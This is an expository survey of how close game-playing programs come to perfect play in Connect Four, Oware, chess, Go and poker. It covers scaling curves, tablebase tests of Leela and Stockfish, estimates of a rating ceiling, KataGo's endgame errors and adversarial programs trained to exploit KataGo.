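Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players place pieces on a 6×6 board, rotate one quarter of it after each turn and try to line up five. Ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of network size and of computation, and flattened only close to optimal play. In both games, a tenfold larger network added roughly 350 Elo points and ten times the computation added roughly 220. Both gains are well below the 500 points that Jones measured for ten times the computation in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference,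 so a slope measured in one game may not predict the slope in another well.

The largest Connect Four programs came within 10 Elo points of Pons's solver, which implies a score of about 48.6% against it. The first player can always win, so a program can beat the solver only if it moves first and never gives away the win. If it moved first in half the games, it must have won about 97% of that half. Kong's programs, by contrast, made mistakes almost immediately. The difference probably reflects the training more than any basic limit on the method in Connect Four.

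The comparison is less exact for Pentago. A complete solution exists, but the benchmark opponent used it only for the first 18 moves, then switched to the best trained program with ten times the usual amount of search. The curves flattened near the level of this opponent, which may make mistakes late in the game.

A rating close to the solver's is also weak evidence of how well a program plays unusual positions. Neumann and Gros tested the Connect Four networks, without search, on positions from random games. Larger networks gave somewhat better move probabilities, but the probabilities were far from the solver's at every size. Larger networks were barely better at estimating who would win. These networks were therefore much closer to champions, which play well in normal games, than to experts, which play well from any position.

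### When progress stops short of the ceiling

A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), offers an explanation for this uneven knowledge. It counts how often each position appeared in a program's games. The n-th most common position appeared with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n, so a few positions were very common and most were rare. The networks judged the common positions best, which was surprising because those positions come early in the game and take an exact solver far longer to evaluate. A network can therefore be wrong about rare positions that a solver evaluates quickly.

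The same study found that in checkers and in Oware, a close relative of awari, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The programs had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros trace the decline to the endgames. In both Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so the same late positions come up often. The largest Oware networks became better at these positions and worse at openings. Openings matter more because search can handle simple endgames with little help from the network. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions and then lost some of that improvement. The evidence for this explanation is stronger in Oware than in checkers, where late positions become common more gradually.

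A learning curve that levels off is therefore weak evidence that a program is near perfect play. In Connect Four, comparison with the solver confirmed that progress had stopped close to perfect play, but in Oware the ratings began to fall while the program was still short of it. Without an oracle or a stronger program for comparison, the two cases could look much the same.

Recent studies have extended these curves to tasks with no known optimum. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess programs may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of computation, since nobody knows the optimal strategy. Chess has a ceiling, but no solver can show where the curve will flatten. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a similar straight line to single-player tasks by comparing two programs' scores as if they had played a match. Its ratings start from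 random behaviour, so they measure how much a program has improved on that baseline but not its distance from the optimum.

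## Chess: perfect endgames and the rating of perfect play

Chess has a known optimum only when most of the pieces are off the board. Tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, so researchers can grade any move in these endings. Nobody has proved whether the starting position, with its 32 pieces, is a win or a draw, though most experts expect a draw. Estimates of how much better a perfect player would be than today's programs therefore rely on ratings, and the estimates differ by more than 20,000 Elo points.

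### What the tablebases cover

A free set of tables covers all of the roughly 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* credits Bojun Guo with computing the set on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory. With eight pieces, the number of positions rises about ninetyfold, to 3.8 × 10^16. A full eight-piece set is "not on the horizon", according to Lichess' *Op1*, but tables for part of it have been public since February 2026. They take up 63 tebibytes and hold about 5.0 × 10^14 positions, which are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but include about half of those that players reach in practice.

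The new tables cover positions with an *opposing pair*, a white and a black pawn that stand in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless a capture happens first, and any capture leaves a seven-piece position whose value is already in the older tables. If another pawn promotes, the opposing pair remains, so the position stays in the set. Marc Bourzutschky, who computed the tables, could therefore ignore the other 98.7% of eight-piece positions. The set is useful because every game starts with eight opposing pairs, and at least one often survives into the endgame.

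Analysts have already used the tables to correct assessments of some famous games. Tigran Petrosian drew a 1976 game against Viktor Korchnoi from a position that was a win for White. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov had exactly one drawing move at a critical moment, and it took analysts about thirty years to establish this.

Even a tablebase is perfect only under the rules used to compute it. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The seven-piece tables account for this rule, but the distances in the eight-piece tables do not, so some eight-piece positions listed as wins may be draws in a tournament game.

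### Engines in solved endings

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learns by the AlphaZero method, using computing power from volunteers. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested it on three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings. They used every position in which the choice of move could change the result, counting mirror images once. A move was an error if it gave up a win or turned a draw into a loss, so slow wins did not count as errors. The network first chose moves without search and then with 400 search steps.

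With three pieces, the network alone made five errors in about 54,000 positions, and with search it made none. The table shows the results for four pieces. The figures for 1,600 steps come from Haque's (2021) master's thesis, which has the same title.

| Ending | Positions | Errors, network alone | Errors, 400 steps | Errors, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
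| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across all six endings, the error rate fell from 0.23% without search to 0.0035% with 400 search steps and 0.0004% with 1,600, or about one position in 230,000. Search could also make up for poor training. An early version of the network, rated 1,717, made 141,104 errors in queen against rook without search but 3,750 with 400 steps, slightly fewer than the fully trained network made without search.

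Errors were more common with five pieces. Haque tested a 1% sample of queen and rook against queen, an ending with some very long wins. The network alone went wrong in 1.86% of positions, and the rate fell to 0.086% with 400 steps and 0.028% with 1,600. At 400 steps, the error rate was about 25 times the four-piece average. Since this is a single difficult ending, the increase is weak evidence of what would happen with six pieces, let alone 32.

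Without search, the network made most of its errors at distances from mate that few positions share, even when the win was close. Self-taught Connect Four programs have also been found to judge rare positions badly. With 400 search steps, the remaining errors in queen against rook were all in positions far from mate.

More search usually corrected the network, but in a few positions it replaced a right move with a wrong one. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the white pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The network gave the pawn move a higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, but it estimated a better result after the king move, 0.146 against 0.105. As a search goes on, these estimates outweigh the initial probabilities, so Leela switched to the king move and still chose it after 1,600 steps. At about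 2,200 steps, the search reached positions where both pawns have become queens and White wins the black queen with a series of checks. The estimate for the pawn move then rose sharply, and from 2,700 steps on Leela chose it.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the tests to Stockfish, which combines a small, fast network with a very deep search. The study sampled 1% of the positions in six five-piece endings where Black has only a pawn besides the king. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.6% of these positions and Leela in 1.7%. The rates varied widely between endings. Stockfish gave up only 0.26% of its wins with queen and rook against pawn, but 4.3% with bishop and knight against pawn. Many of its errors were strange by human standards. In 87% of its failures to win with queen and rook, the black pawn was already under attack, and a person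 would normally capture it.

When Sadmine and colleagues added search in four of the four-piece cases, searching at most 400 positions removed a large share of both engines' errors. They had set both engines to a rating of 2,850, the highest that Stockfish's adjustable strength setting offered, so a full-strength version might do better. Testing Stockfish without search also removes its main strength. Garrido Merchán found a similar dependence on search in 2026 with the hand-written networks described earlier. An opponent that used the same evaluation and looked two half-moves ahead beat them every time.

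In a later talk on this work, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero-type programs are not close to perfect play. Their conclusion rests partly on tests in Go, and it seems too harsh for the simplest chess endings, where Leela got almost everything right with only a modest search. In tournaments, engines search far longer and can often consult the tablebase. However, these endings are the easiest part of chess, and accuracy in them does not show how well engines handle a position with 25 pieces.

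### People in the same endings

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used tablebases to grade human moves in positions with up to six pieces. It covered 24.6 million positions from amateur games online and 880,000 from international tournaments between the world's best players. It left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse.

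The most useful predictor of an error was the *blunder potential* β, the share of legal moves that worsen the position's value. The error rate roughly followed

β / (c − (c − 1)β),

where c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of 6.3% for amateurs and 1.0% for tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, it gives 38% and 8.3%.

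The position could matter more than the player's skill. Players rated 2,700, among the best in the world, made more errors in positions where nine in ten possible moves were blunders than players rated 1,200 made where three in ten were. In a few common positions, stronger players even made errors more often than weaker ones.

Comparisons with Leela can only be rough, because Leela was tested on every possible position, while the human data cover only positions that arose in games. With 400 search steps, Leela made less than one error per 1,000 positions, even in the difficult five-piece ending. By the formula, top players reach about that accuracy only when roughly nine in ten legal moves are safe.

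### A limit from the Elo formula

For the full game, computer scientist Ken Regan proposes a way to set an upper bound on the rating of perfect play without knowing what perfect play looks like, in the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He calls a strategy *top-class* if it averages at least 25% against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. He considers it plausible that the best engines are top-class on ordinary hardware, with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move, if their choice of moves is slightly random. Without that randomness, an opponent who knew the program could steer every game toward a position where it errs.

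No opponent can score more than 75% against a top-class engine. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 191 points. Regan rounds this to 200 and, given Stockfish 17's rating, concludes that no player can be rated above the 3,800s. He considers 3,500 to 4,000 a reasonable range.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that the engine would score at least 25% against any opponent. If it could score only 10% against its most difficult opponent, the limit would be 382 points above the engine's rating, and at 1% it would be 798 points above. A player that reliably scored more than 75% against the engine would disprove the assumption, but failure to find one would not prove it, because nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent.

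An earlier version of the argument shows how quickly the margin can shrink. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan assumed that a slightly randomised version of the Stockfish of the time would score at least 10–15% against anyone. Given its rating of 3,226, this put perfect play at about 3,500 to 3,600. (The post equates such a score with drawing two or three games in 20, but that would be only 5–7.5%, which gives a limit of about 3,660 to 3,740.) An informal essay, *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, rates Stockfish 8, the version from that period, at 3,378 and Stockfish 17 at 3,640. By these figures, the old version would score about 18% against the new one, which is consistent with the 2017 assumption. But ordinary development has already gained 262 of the 301 to 382 points that the assumption allowed. Either Stockfish 17 is within about 120 points of the limit or the assumption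 was too optimistic.

The final number also depends on the rating list. CCRL's *Blitz Rating List* (2026), which ranks engines by their results in fast games, puts Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792. Adding 191 points gives 3,983, whereas starting from 3,640 gives 3,831. Most of that difference comes from how the lists set their scales.

Regan has also estimated the rating of perfect play from human games. Stronger players make smaller errors, as measured by an engine, so he fits a line to ratings and average errors and extends it to an error of zero. For classical tournament games from the second half of 2024, the line reached zero error at a rating of 3,193, well below the ratings of existing engines. For online blitz it reached zero above 4,600, though he suggests that allowing for faster play and a more generous rating system would bring this down to about 3,800. The main problem is that the engine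 grading the moves, in the mode he used, played at about 3,100 to 3,200, so it could not reliably detect the errors of stronger players.

### Why other estimates are much higher

Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, proposed an Elo ceiling of about 4,000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026). He argues that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always steer the game toward one, so extra strength eventually stops producing wins. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but he gives no calculation that puts it at 4,000. A reader replied that around 2010 he had estimated a ceiling of about 3,800 by extrapolating the rising share of draws in computer chess games. He now thinks that figure may be slightly too high.

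Four other methods give results from about 5,200 to 25,300.

A comparison with random play gives an estimated upper limit on the rating of perfect play. Suppose a player chooses at random among 35 legal moves for 40 moves, and only one move each time avoids a loss. The chance of drawing against a perfect opponent is then (1/35)^40, or about 1.7 × 10^−62, and the expected score is half that. Under the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 24,800 points. Random play was rated 477 in one tournament of unusual chess programs, so perfect play would be rated at most about 25,300. In most positions several moves keep the draw, so the true gap should be smaller.

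If the weaker player instead chooses at random among three sensible moves, one of which always keeps the draw, the gap falls to about 7,750 points. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached, is surely stronger than such a player. Adding the gap to his rating gives an upper limit of about 10,600 for the rating of perfect play.

In a 2013 experiment by Diogo Ferreira, the engine Houdini gained about 66 rating points for each extra half-move of search and reached an estimated rating of 2,894 at a depth of 20. Extending the trend to 80 half-moves, the length of a 40-move game, gives a rating of about 6,900.

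Stronger players draw more often. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to draw rates at different ratings, and the line reaches 100% at a rating of about 5,200. If players below that level still win some games from a drawn starting position, somebody must be making mistakes, so perfect play must be rated higher than those players.

Regan's limit is compatible with the two based on weak players because all three are upper limits, and any rating below 3,830 is also below 25,300. Regan's is lower because he assumes much more about how well an engine would do against a perfect player. The other two methods contradict his limit, but both extend a straight line far beyond the data. Extra search cannot keep adding 66 points per half-move once nearly every game is a draw, and the draw rate may level off before it reaches 100%.

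The results also depend heavily on the assumed length of a game. Engine games in one large collection averaged 64 moves, not 40. Using that length raises the limit based on random play to about 40,100, the limit based on sensible play to 15,200 and the estimate based on search depth to 10,100. The true strength of perfect play doesn't depend on which average we use. Elo's formula has no empirical support at rating differences this large, because nobody could play enough games to observe a score of 10^−62.

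### Perfect play and the highest rating

A deeper problem with all the estimates is that perfect players can have very different ratings. Perfect play only requires a player never to worsen the value of a position. If the starting position is a draw, almost every reasonable first move probably keeps the draw, and so do many unreasonable ones. A player who picked at random among the drawing moves would be perfect, but it would drift into passive positions with few chances to win, until only one or two moves held the draw. It would always find one of them, so it could never lose, but a strong engine could draw against it quite easily.

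A perfect player's rating would depend mainly on its opponents. If it drew every game against engines rated 3,600, it would be rated 3,600. If it won one game in ten and drew the rest, it would score 55% and be rated 35 points higher. A second perfect player could choose the drawing moves most likely to lead its opponents into mistakes. If it won four games in ten against the same engines and drew the rest, it would be rated 147 points above them. Both players would do equally well by the tablebase standard, because neither ever makes an error.

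Engines also have to choose among moves that all draw. In the forum thread *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?* (2026), Uri Blass suggests that Stockfish may be poor at beating weaker engines from drawn endings because it often rates all the drawing moves at exactly 0.00. These ratings don't distinguish the moves that are harder for the opponent to answer. Anderson and colleagues call choosing such difficult moves *speculative play*. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a consistent imbalance in human results from positions that engines rate as equal, which suggests that these positions can be much harder for one side.

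A player concerned only with results might go further and make a losing move that Stockfish will fail to punish. It could then score better against Stockfish than any perfect player does, yet lose to a perfect player. Elo ratings cannot represent this properly, because they place all players on a single scale.

One way to choose among perfect players without specifying an opponent is to imagine a version of chess in which each chosen move has a tiny chance of being replaced by a random legal move. Some drawn positions are easier to lose by accident than others, so they are no longer equivalent, and there is usually a single best move. Nobody has calculated how a player that always chose the best move in this version would do against real engines.

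The main objection came from Peter Gerdes, who argued in the comments on *Truth From Zero?* that a player maximises its rating by pushing imperfect opponents into mistakes, which perfect play does not require. Regan replied that his own argument covers every strategy, including one that exploits its opponent. He is correct, but this makes the 25% assumption more demanding. To break the limit, a player that never lost would have to win more than half its games against a randomised Stockfish. A perfect player that chose drawing moves at random would probably win far fewer, but one that knew Stockfish's habits in detail might win enough.

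### Evidence from games at piece odds

Games in which one side starts without a piece show how much a program can gain by playing for its opponent's mistakes. An engine that starts without its queen is almost certainly lost against correct play. All moves from a lost position have the same value, so any of them counts as perfect play in the strict sense.

Ordinary Stockfish plays poorly when it starts with pieces missing. In *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, an amateur rated about 1,300 reports being able to beat it when it started without a queen. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), Leela's developers trained a special network on games in which White was the stronger player, so it learned from positions where the opponent could be expected to make mistakes.

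Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an 18-game match in which Leela gave grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman a knight, won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, so extreme time pressure does not explain the score. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost blitz matches to Leela by 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. He drew the match at queen odds, which was played with even less time per game.

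Leela achieves this with moves that are not objectively the best. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that keeping up the tension matters more, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) shows that the engine's opponents had little room for error. Among those who started with an extra rook, nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on the Lichess scale, and some lost with 90–92%.

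Stockfish is stronger than Leela in ordinary games. RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Leela* lists 968 games from an engine championship, of which Stockfish won 262, drew 606 and lost 100. Its score was 58.4%, which corresponds to a lead of about 59 Elo points. The better engine in normal chess can therefore be much worse in odds games.

These matches are weaker evidence about how well a perfect player could do against Stockfish, because setting traps works best against players who often fall into them. Even grandmasters make plenty of mistakes in fast, complicated games, and Stockfish makes far fewer.

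### What draws reveal

If chess is a draw, perfect players would draw every game, so a rising draw rate might look like a sign that play is nearing perfection. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games are already draws. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, notes that 54% of the games in the 34th world championship final had finished by August 2026, twenty months after it began, all as draws. A participant in the forum thread *ELO rating* points to an earlier final in which the only decisive games resulted from a player's death.

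Draw rates between engines are lower and vary widely. The rate was 62.6% in the match between Stockfish 18 and Leela, and 45.9% across the nearly two million games on the CCRL blitz list. Many of the CCRL games, however, paired engines of very different strength.

The choice of openings also affects these numbers. According to the same forum thread, Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings in their regular tests in June 2023 because decisive games had become too rare to measure progress. The test games now start from positions that favour one side. A new version can therefore gain rating points in these tests while drawing almost every game against its predecessor from the normal starting position.

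Rating gaps between engines depend on the starting positions used, which complicates every estimate in this section. One participant in the thread claims that, with three minutes per move on a modern computer, an engine within 200 points of Stockfish would never lose to it from a balanced position. By the Elo formula, a 200-point lead should produce a score of 76%. If nearly all the games are drawn instead, the two engines are almost level in normal chess, and the 200 points mostly reflect results from unbalanced openings. Stockfish could likewise be very close to perfect play from the starting position and much further from it in difficult positions.

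Decisive games are more informative than draws. A fixed starting position has one value, so if each side wins some games from it, somebody must have made an error. This inference is less certain when the openings vary, because some of them may be won from the start. A draw can come from flawless play, from errors that cancel out, as they often did in awari, or from weak moves that were never bad enough to lose. Chess seems to leave a good deal of room for such moves, since a player can often be a pawn behind and still draw.

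The correspondence results also come from a limited sample. Quick draws finish first, so the unfinished games may be more eventful. Even 100 draws in a row would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% decisive games. If both players rely on similar engines, they may overlook the same winning moves and keep drawing, however far both are from perfect play.

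## Go: errors that winning does not reveal

In chess, players can make errors and still draw. Go has almost no draws, but a player can lose points throughout a game and still win if the opponent loses more. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, 19×19 in the standard game. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation called *komi*, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties.

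### How much of Go is solved

Computer proofs exist only for boards of up to 30 points, while the standard board has 361. A Dutch team solved 5×5 in 2003 and most rectangles of up to 30 points by 2009, but it simplified the rules about repetition. The Chinese rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, a ban known as *positional superko*. Under this rule, whether a move is legal can depend on how the position was reached, so a solver can't simply store a position's result and reuse it whenever that position comes up again.

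Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found conditions under which a solver can safely reuse a stored proof. If the proof shows that Black wins from a position, and the solver reaches that position by a new route, the main danger is that one of Black's moves in the proof would recreate a board from that route and so be illegal. If one of White's moves becomes illegal for this reason, the proof still holds, because White only has fewer options. The solver also has to exclude proofs in which the old route had made a White move illegal. On the 3×7 board, reusing proofs cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

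Their program solved 5×5 in 16 minutes, compared with more than five hours for the previous solver on slower hardware. It also found the superko values of 23 further boards, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules. With perfect play, Black takes the whole board on 5×5 and wins by 25 points, but on 5×6 Black wins by only 4.

On the 4×7 board, the game's value depends on the repetition rule. Black wins all 28 points under the older, simplified rules but only 12 under superko. In the line the Dutch team published as optimal, White tries to save a group with a capture that Black may not immediately reverse. Under the simplified rules, a pass lifts that ban, so Black retakes and kills the group. Under superko the ban stays, both players pass, and the group survives.

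Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving the 6×6 board would take at least 10^14 search steps, or about 50 days on their 192-thread machine, and consider it out of reach without a better method. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. If that rate held, solving 19×19 would take at least 10^110 times as much work as the largest boards solved so far.

### Endgames that split into separate battles

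Programs can still solve some full-board positions exactly. Late in a game, walls of safe stones often divide the disputed points into small areas, and a move in one area doesn't affect what is possible in the others. Ten such areas, each with ten possible positions, give 10^10 combinations, but a solver that treats the areas separately needs to analyse only 100 local positions.

The solver then has to decide where to play first. Go players place stones of different colours, so the local values are more complicated than the Nim piles that represent the parts of a Sprouts position. For each move, the solver calculates an *incentive*, which measures how much the move improves the player's position. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, its move is optimal and the solver doesn't need to search. Sometimes two incentives are not comparable, for instance when one move gains more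 immediately but the other leaves a threat that the opponent must answer. The solver then searches only among the best candidates. It can solve endgames whose solutions are more than 60 moves long.

### KataGo against the exact solver

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns mainly by the AlphaZero method. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on 22 endgame problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White is to play and can win by half a point, usually with only one or two correct moves. They also used versions of the problems with clearer walls between the areas, and two larger sets of easier positions derived from them. They tested a weak and a strong network, each with no search and with 100 search steps, and averaged five runs.

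| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 steps | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The same program was wrong on one position in four or one in 300, depending on the test set. Many of the easier positions have four to ten winning moves, so a player can often find one without fully understanding the position.

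Husna and Müller then doubled the search repeatedly, up to 102,400 steps. In the chess endings described earlier, more search removed nearly all of Leela's errors. Here the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. The size of the fall means little, because each set has only 22 problems and each problem counts for 4.5 percentage points, but individual problems show what went wrong. In one, KataGo put White's chance of winning below 40% whatever White played, although one move wins by force. After 25,600 steps, it was spending almost all its search on a losing move. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 steps and later abandoned it for a losing one. It rated both winning and losing moves highly in that position, so its ratings gave further search little guidance.

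KataGo, using 500 search steps per move, also played matches against the exact solver. Starting from the positions in the perfect games, it kept its win 90.8% of the time. The solver never makes a mistake, so a single losing move anywhere in the endgame cost KataGo the game.

Even when KataGo won, it often missed the move with the best incentive. In 345 of the simplified positions, one incentive was better than all the others. With 100 steps, the strong network chose a winning move in all 345, but chose the move with the best incentive in only 73.8%. A record of wins and losses doesn't show these errors because the weaker moves still win.

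The positions that defeat KataGo tend to contain several long corridors, which are narrow strips of empty points that one player can push into and the other can block. The corridors differ only slightly in value, and the order in which they are played decides the game. KataGo often plays a simple capture that is worth slightly less. Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems to make such differences matter, with many corridors on one board and a margin of half a point. Ordinary games rarely have both features, and KataGo is usually so far ahead of a human opponent by the endgame that a small loss doesn't change the result. The error rates therefore don't apply to its normal endgames, and no exact solver can evaluate its openings or middle games.

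### Programs trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a much larger weakness by training a program, the adversary, specifically to exploit KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

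The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. With ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

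The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. The weakness appears in more than one version of KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's method from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. Later versions learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against a repaired version that used 4,096 steps of search per move.

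Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

- *More training on known attacks.* KataGo's developers kept adding examples, but a new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version.
- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the latest one, whose training had taken about a quarter as much computation as KataGo's.
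- *A different kind of network.* They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board more directly, and trained it from scratch. It lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

All three results are for 65,536 search steps per move. The repairs made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the KataGo from the nine-round experiment at 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, every repaired program did much better against previously known attacks than against newly trained ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, and people find all of them easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that it and its opponent both misjudge.

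### Average strength and the worst case

These wins set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which researchers can calculate exactly for some forms of poker but not for Go. Two perfect players who each took Black in half their games would each win half. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games under the same conditions gains 0.473 wins per game over that result, out of a possible 0.5. KataGo's worst-case performance at 4,096 steps was therefore almost as bad as that of a beginner who loses every game.

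That comparison mostly shows the limits of the measure. A perfect player would probably beat KataGo nearly every time too, because one losing error per game is enough. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game this complex, but they were surprised that such a poor player could exploit those weaknesses so reliably. How little compute it takes to train a winning opponent, and how weak that opponent is otherwise, are better evidence of KataGo's worst case than the win rate alone.

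The result is also relevant to Regan's limit for chess ratings, which assumes that the best engines would score at least 25% against any opponent. KataGo, which professionals had used for analysis since 2019, scored 2.7% against the adversary at 4,096 steps, though many people might have assumed it would also score at least 25% against anyone. Chess engines may be harder to exploit, partly because they can often escape with a draw. However, ordinary games would not have revealed KataGo's weakness, so strong results in ordinary chess games are limited evidence for Regan's assumption.

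### How many stones against a perfect player?

Go players traditionally measure differences in strength in *handicap stones*, extra black stones that the weaker player places on the board before the game begins. Professionals long wondered how many they would need against the "God of Go", an imaginary perfect player. According to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, the general view before 2016 was that a top player would need two. Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, and Lee Sedol both gave that answer. In a forum post in *Human level far below the optimum*, hyperpape recalls a top professional who said three, and another participant thinks this was Otake Hideo.

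Professionals were guessing about a perfect player they had never faced, and they soon misjudged AlphaGo even after seeing its games against the European champion. They concluded that it would need a handicap of at least two stones against Lee Sedol, but in March 2016 it beat him 4–1 with no handicap. AlphaGo had had several months to improve, but the error was still large compared with the two-stone gap that professionals imagined between themselves and perfect play.

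A match in July 2026 came closer to testing the old estimate. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo. He resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*), but won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. If the best human needs about two stones against KataGo, and KataGo is imperfect, that estimate was probably too low.

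The match is weak evidence for any exact number, though, because it had only three games. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of the three about 22% of the time. The conditions also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. If KataGo had been given more time, an even match might have required a different handicap, far more likely more than two stones than fewer.

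Points are a finer measure than stones. 羊城晚报 values the two-stone start at about 17 points, and 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* puts Shin's initial lead in the third game at 18.5 points. He therefore gave up roughly 13 points of his lead in the second game and 7 in the third. Some of that may have been deliberate, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to avoid risky fights.

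A perfect player's strategy when giving a handicap is also unclear. With two extra stones, Black almost certainly has a winning position, so White's best practical chance is to provoke mistakes, as in chess at piece odds. A perfect player who only minimized the losing margin might overcome a smaller handicap than one who set traps.

The number of stones also depends on the opponent. The expert on Wang's team gave a KataGo program nine stones and still beat it, though a human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

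## Poker: distance from an unbeatable strategy

Researchers cannot calculate KataGo's exploitability, but they have calculated the exploitability of a series of programs that play one widely played form of poker. They have also found a strategy for that game that loses almost nothing to any opponent.

### Why the best strategy is a mixture

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so every position has at least one best move. In poker, each player holds private cards, and a bet gives the opponent information about them. A player who bets only with strong hands wins little, because opponents learn to fold.

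A simplified game shows what the best strategy looks like. The pot contains 2 chips. Player A has a winning hand half the time and a losing hand otherwise, and player B can't see which. A can check, which ends the hand, or bet 2 more chips, which B can call or fold to. A always bets with a winning hand, so the only question is how often to bluff with a losing one:

- If A never bluffs, B can fold to every bet, and A averages 1 chip per hand.
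- If A always bluffs, B can call every bet. A then wins 4 chips with a winning hand and loses 2 with a losing one, which also averages 1.
- If A bluffs with half of the losing hands, A averages 1.5 chips whether B calls or folds.

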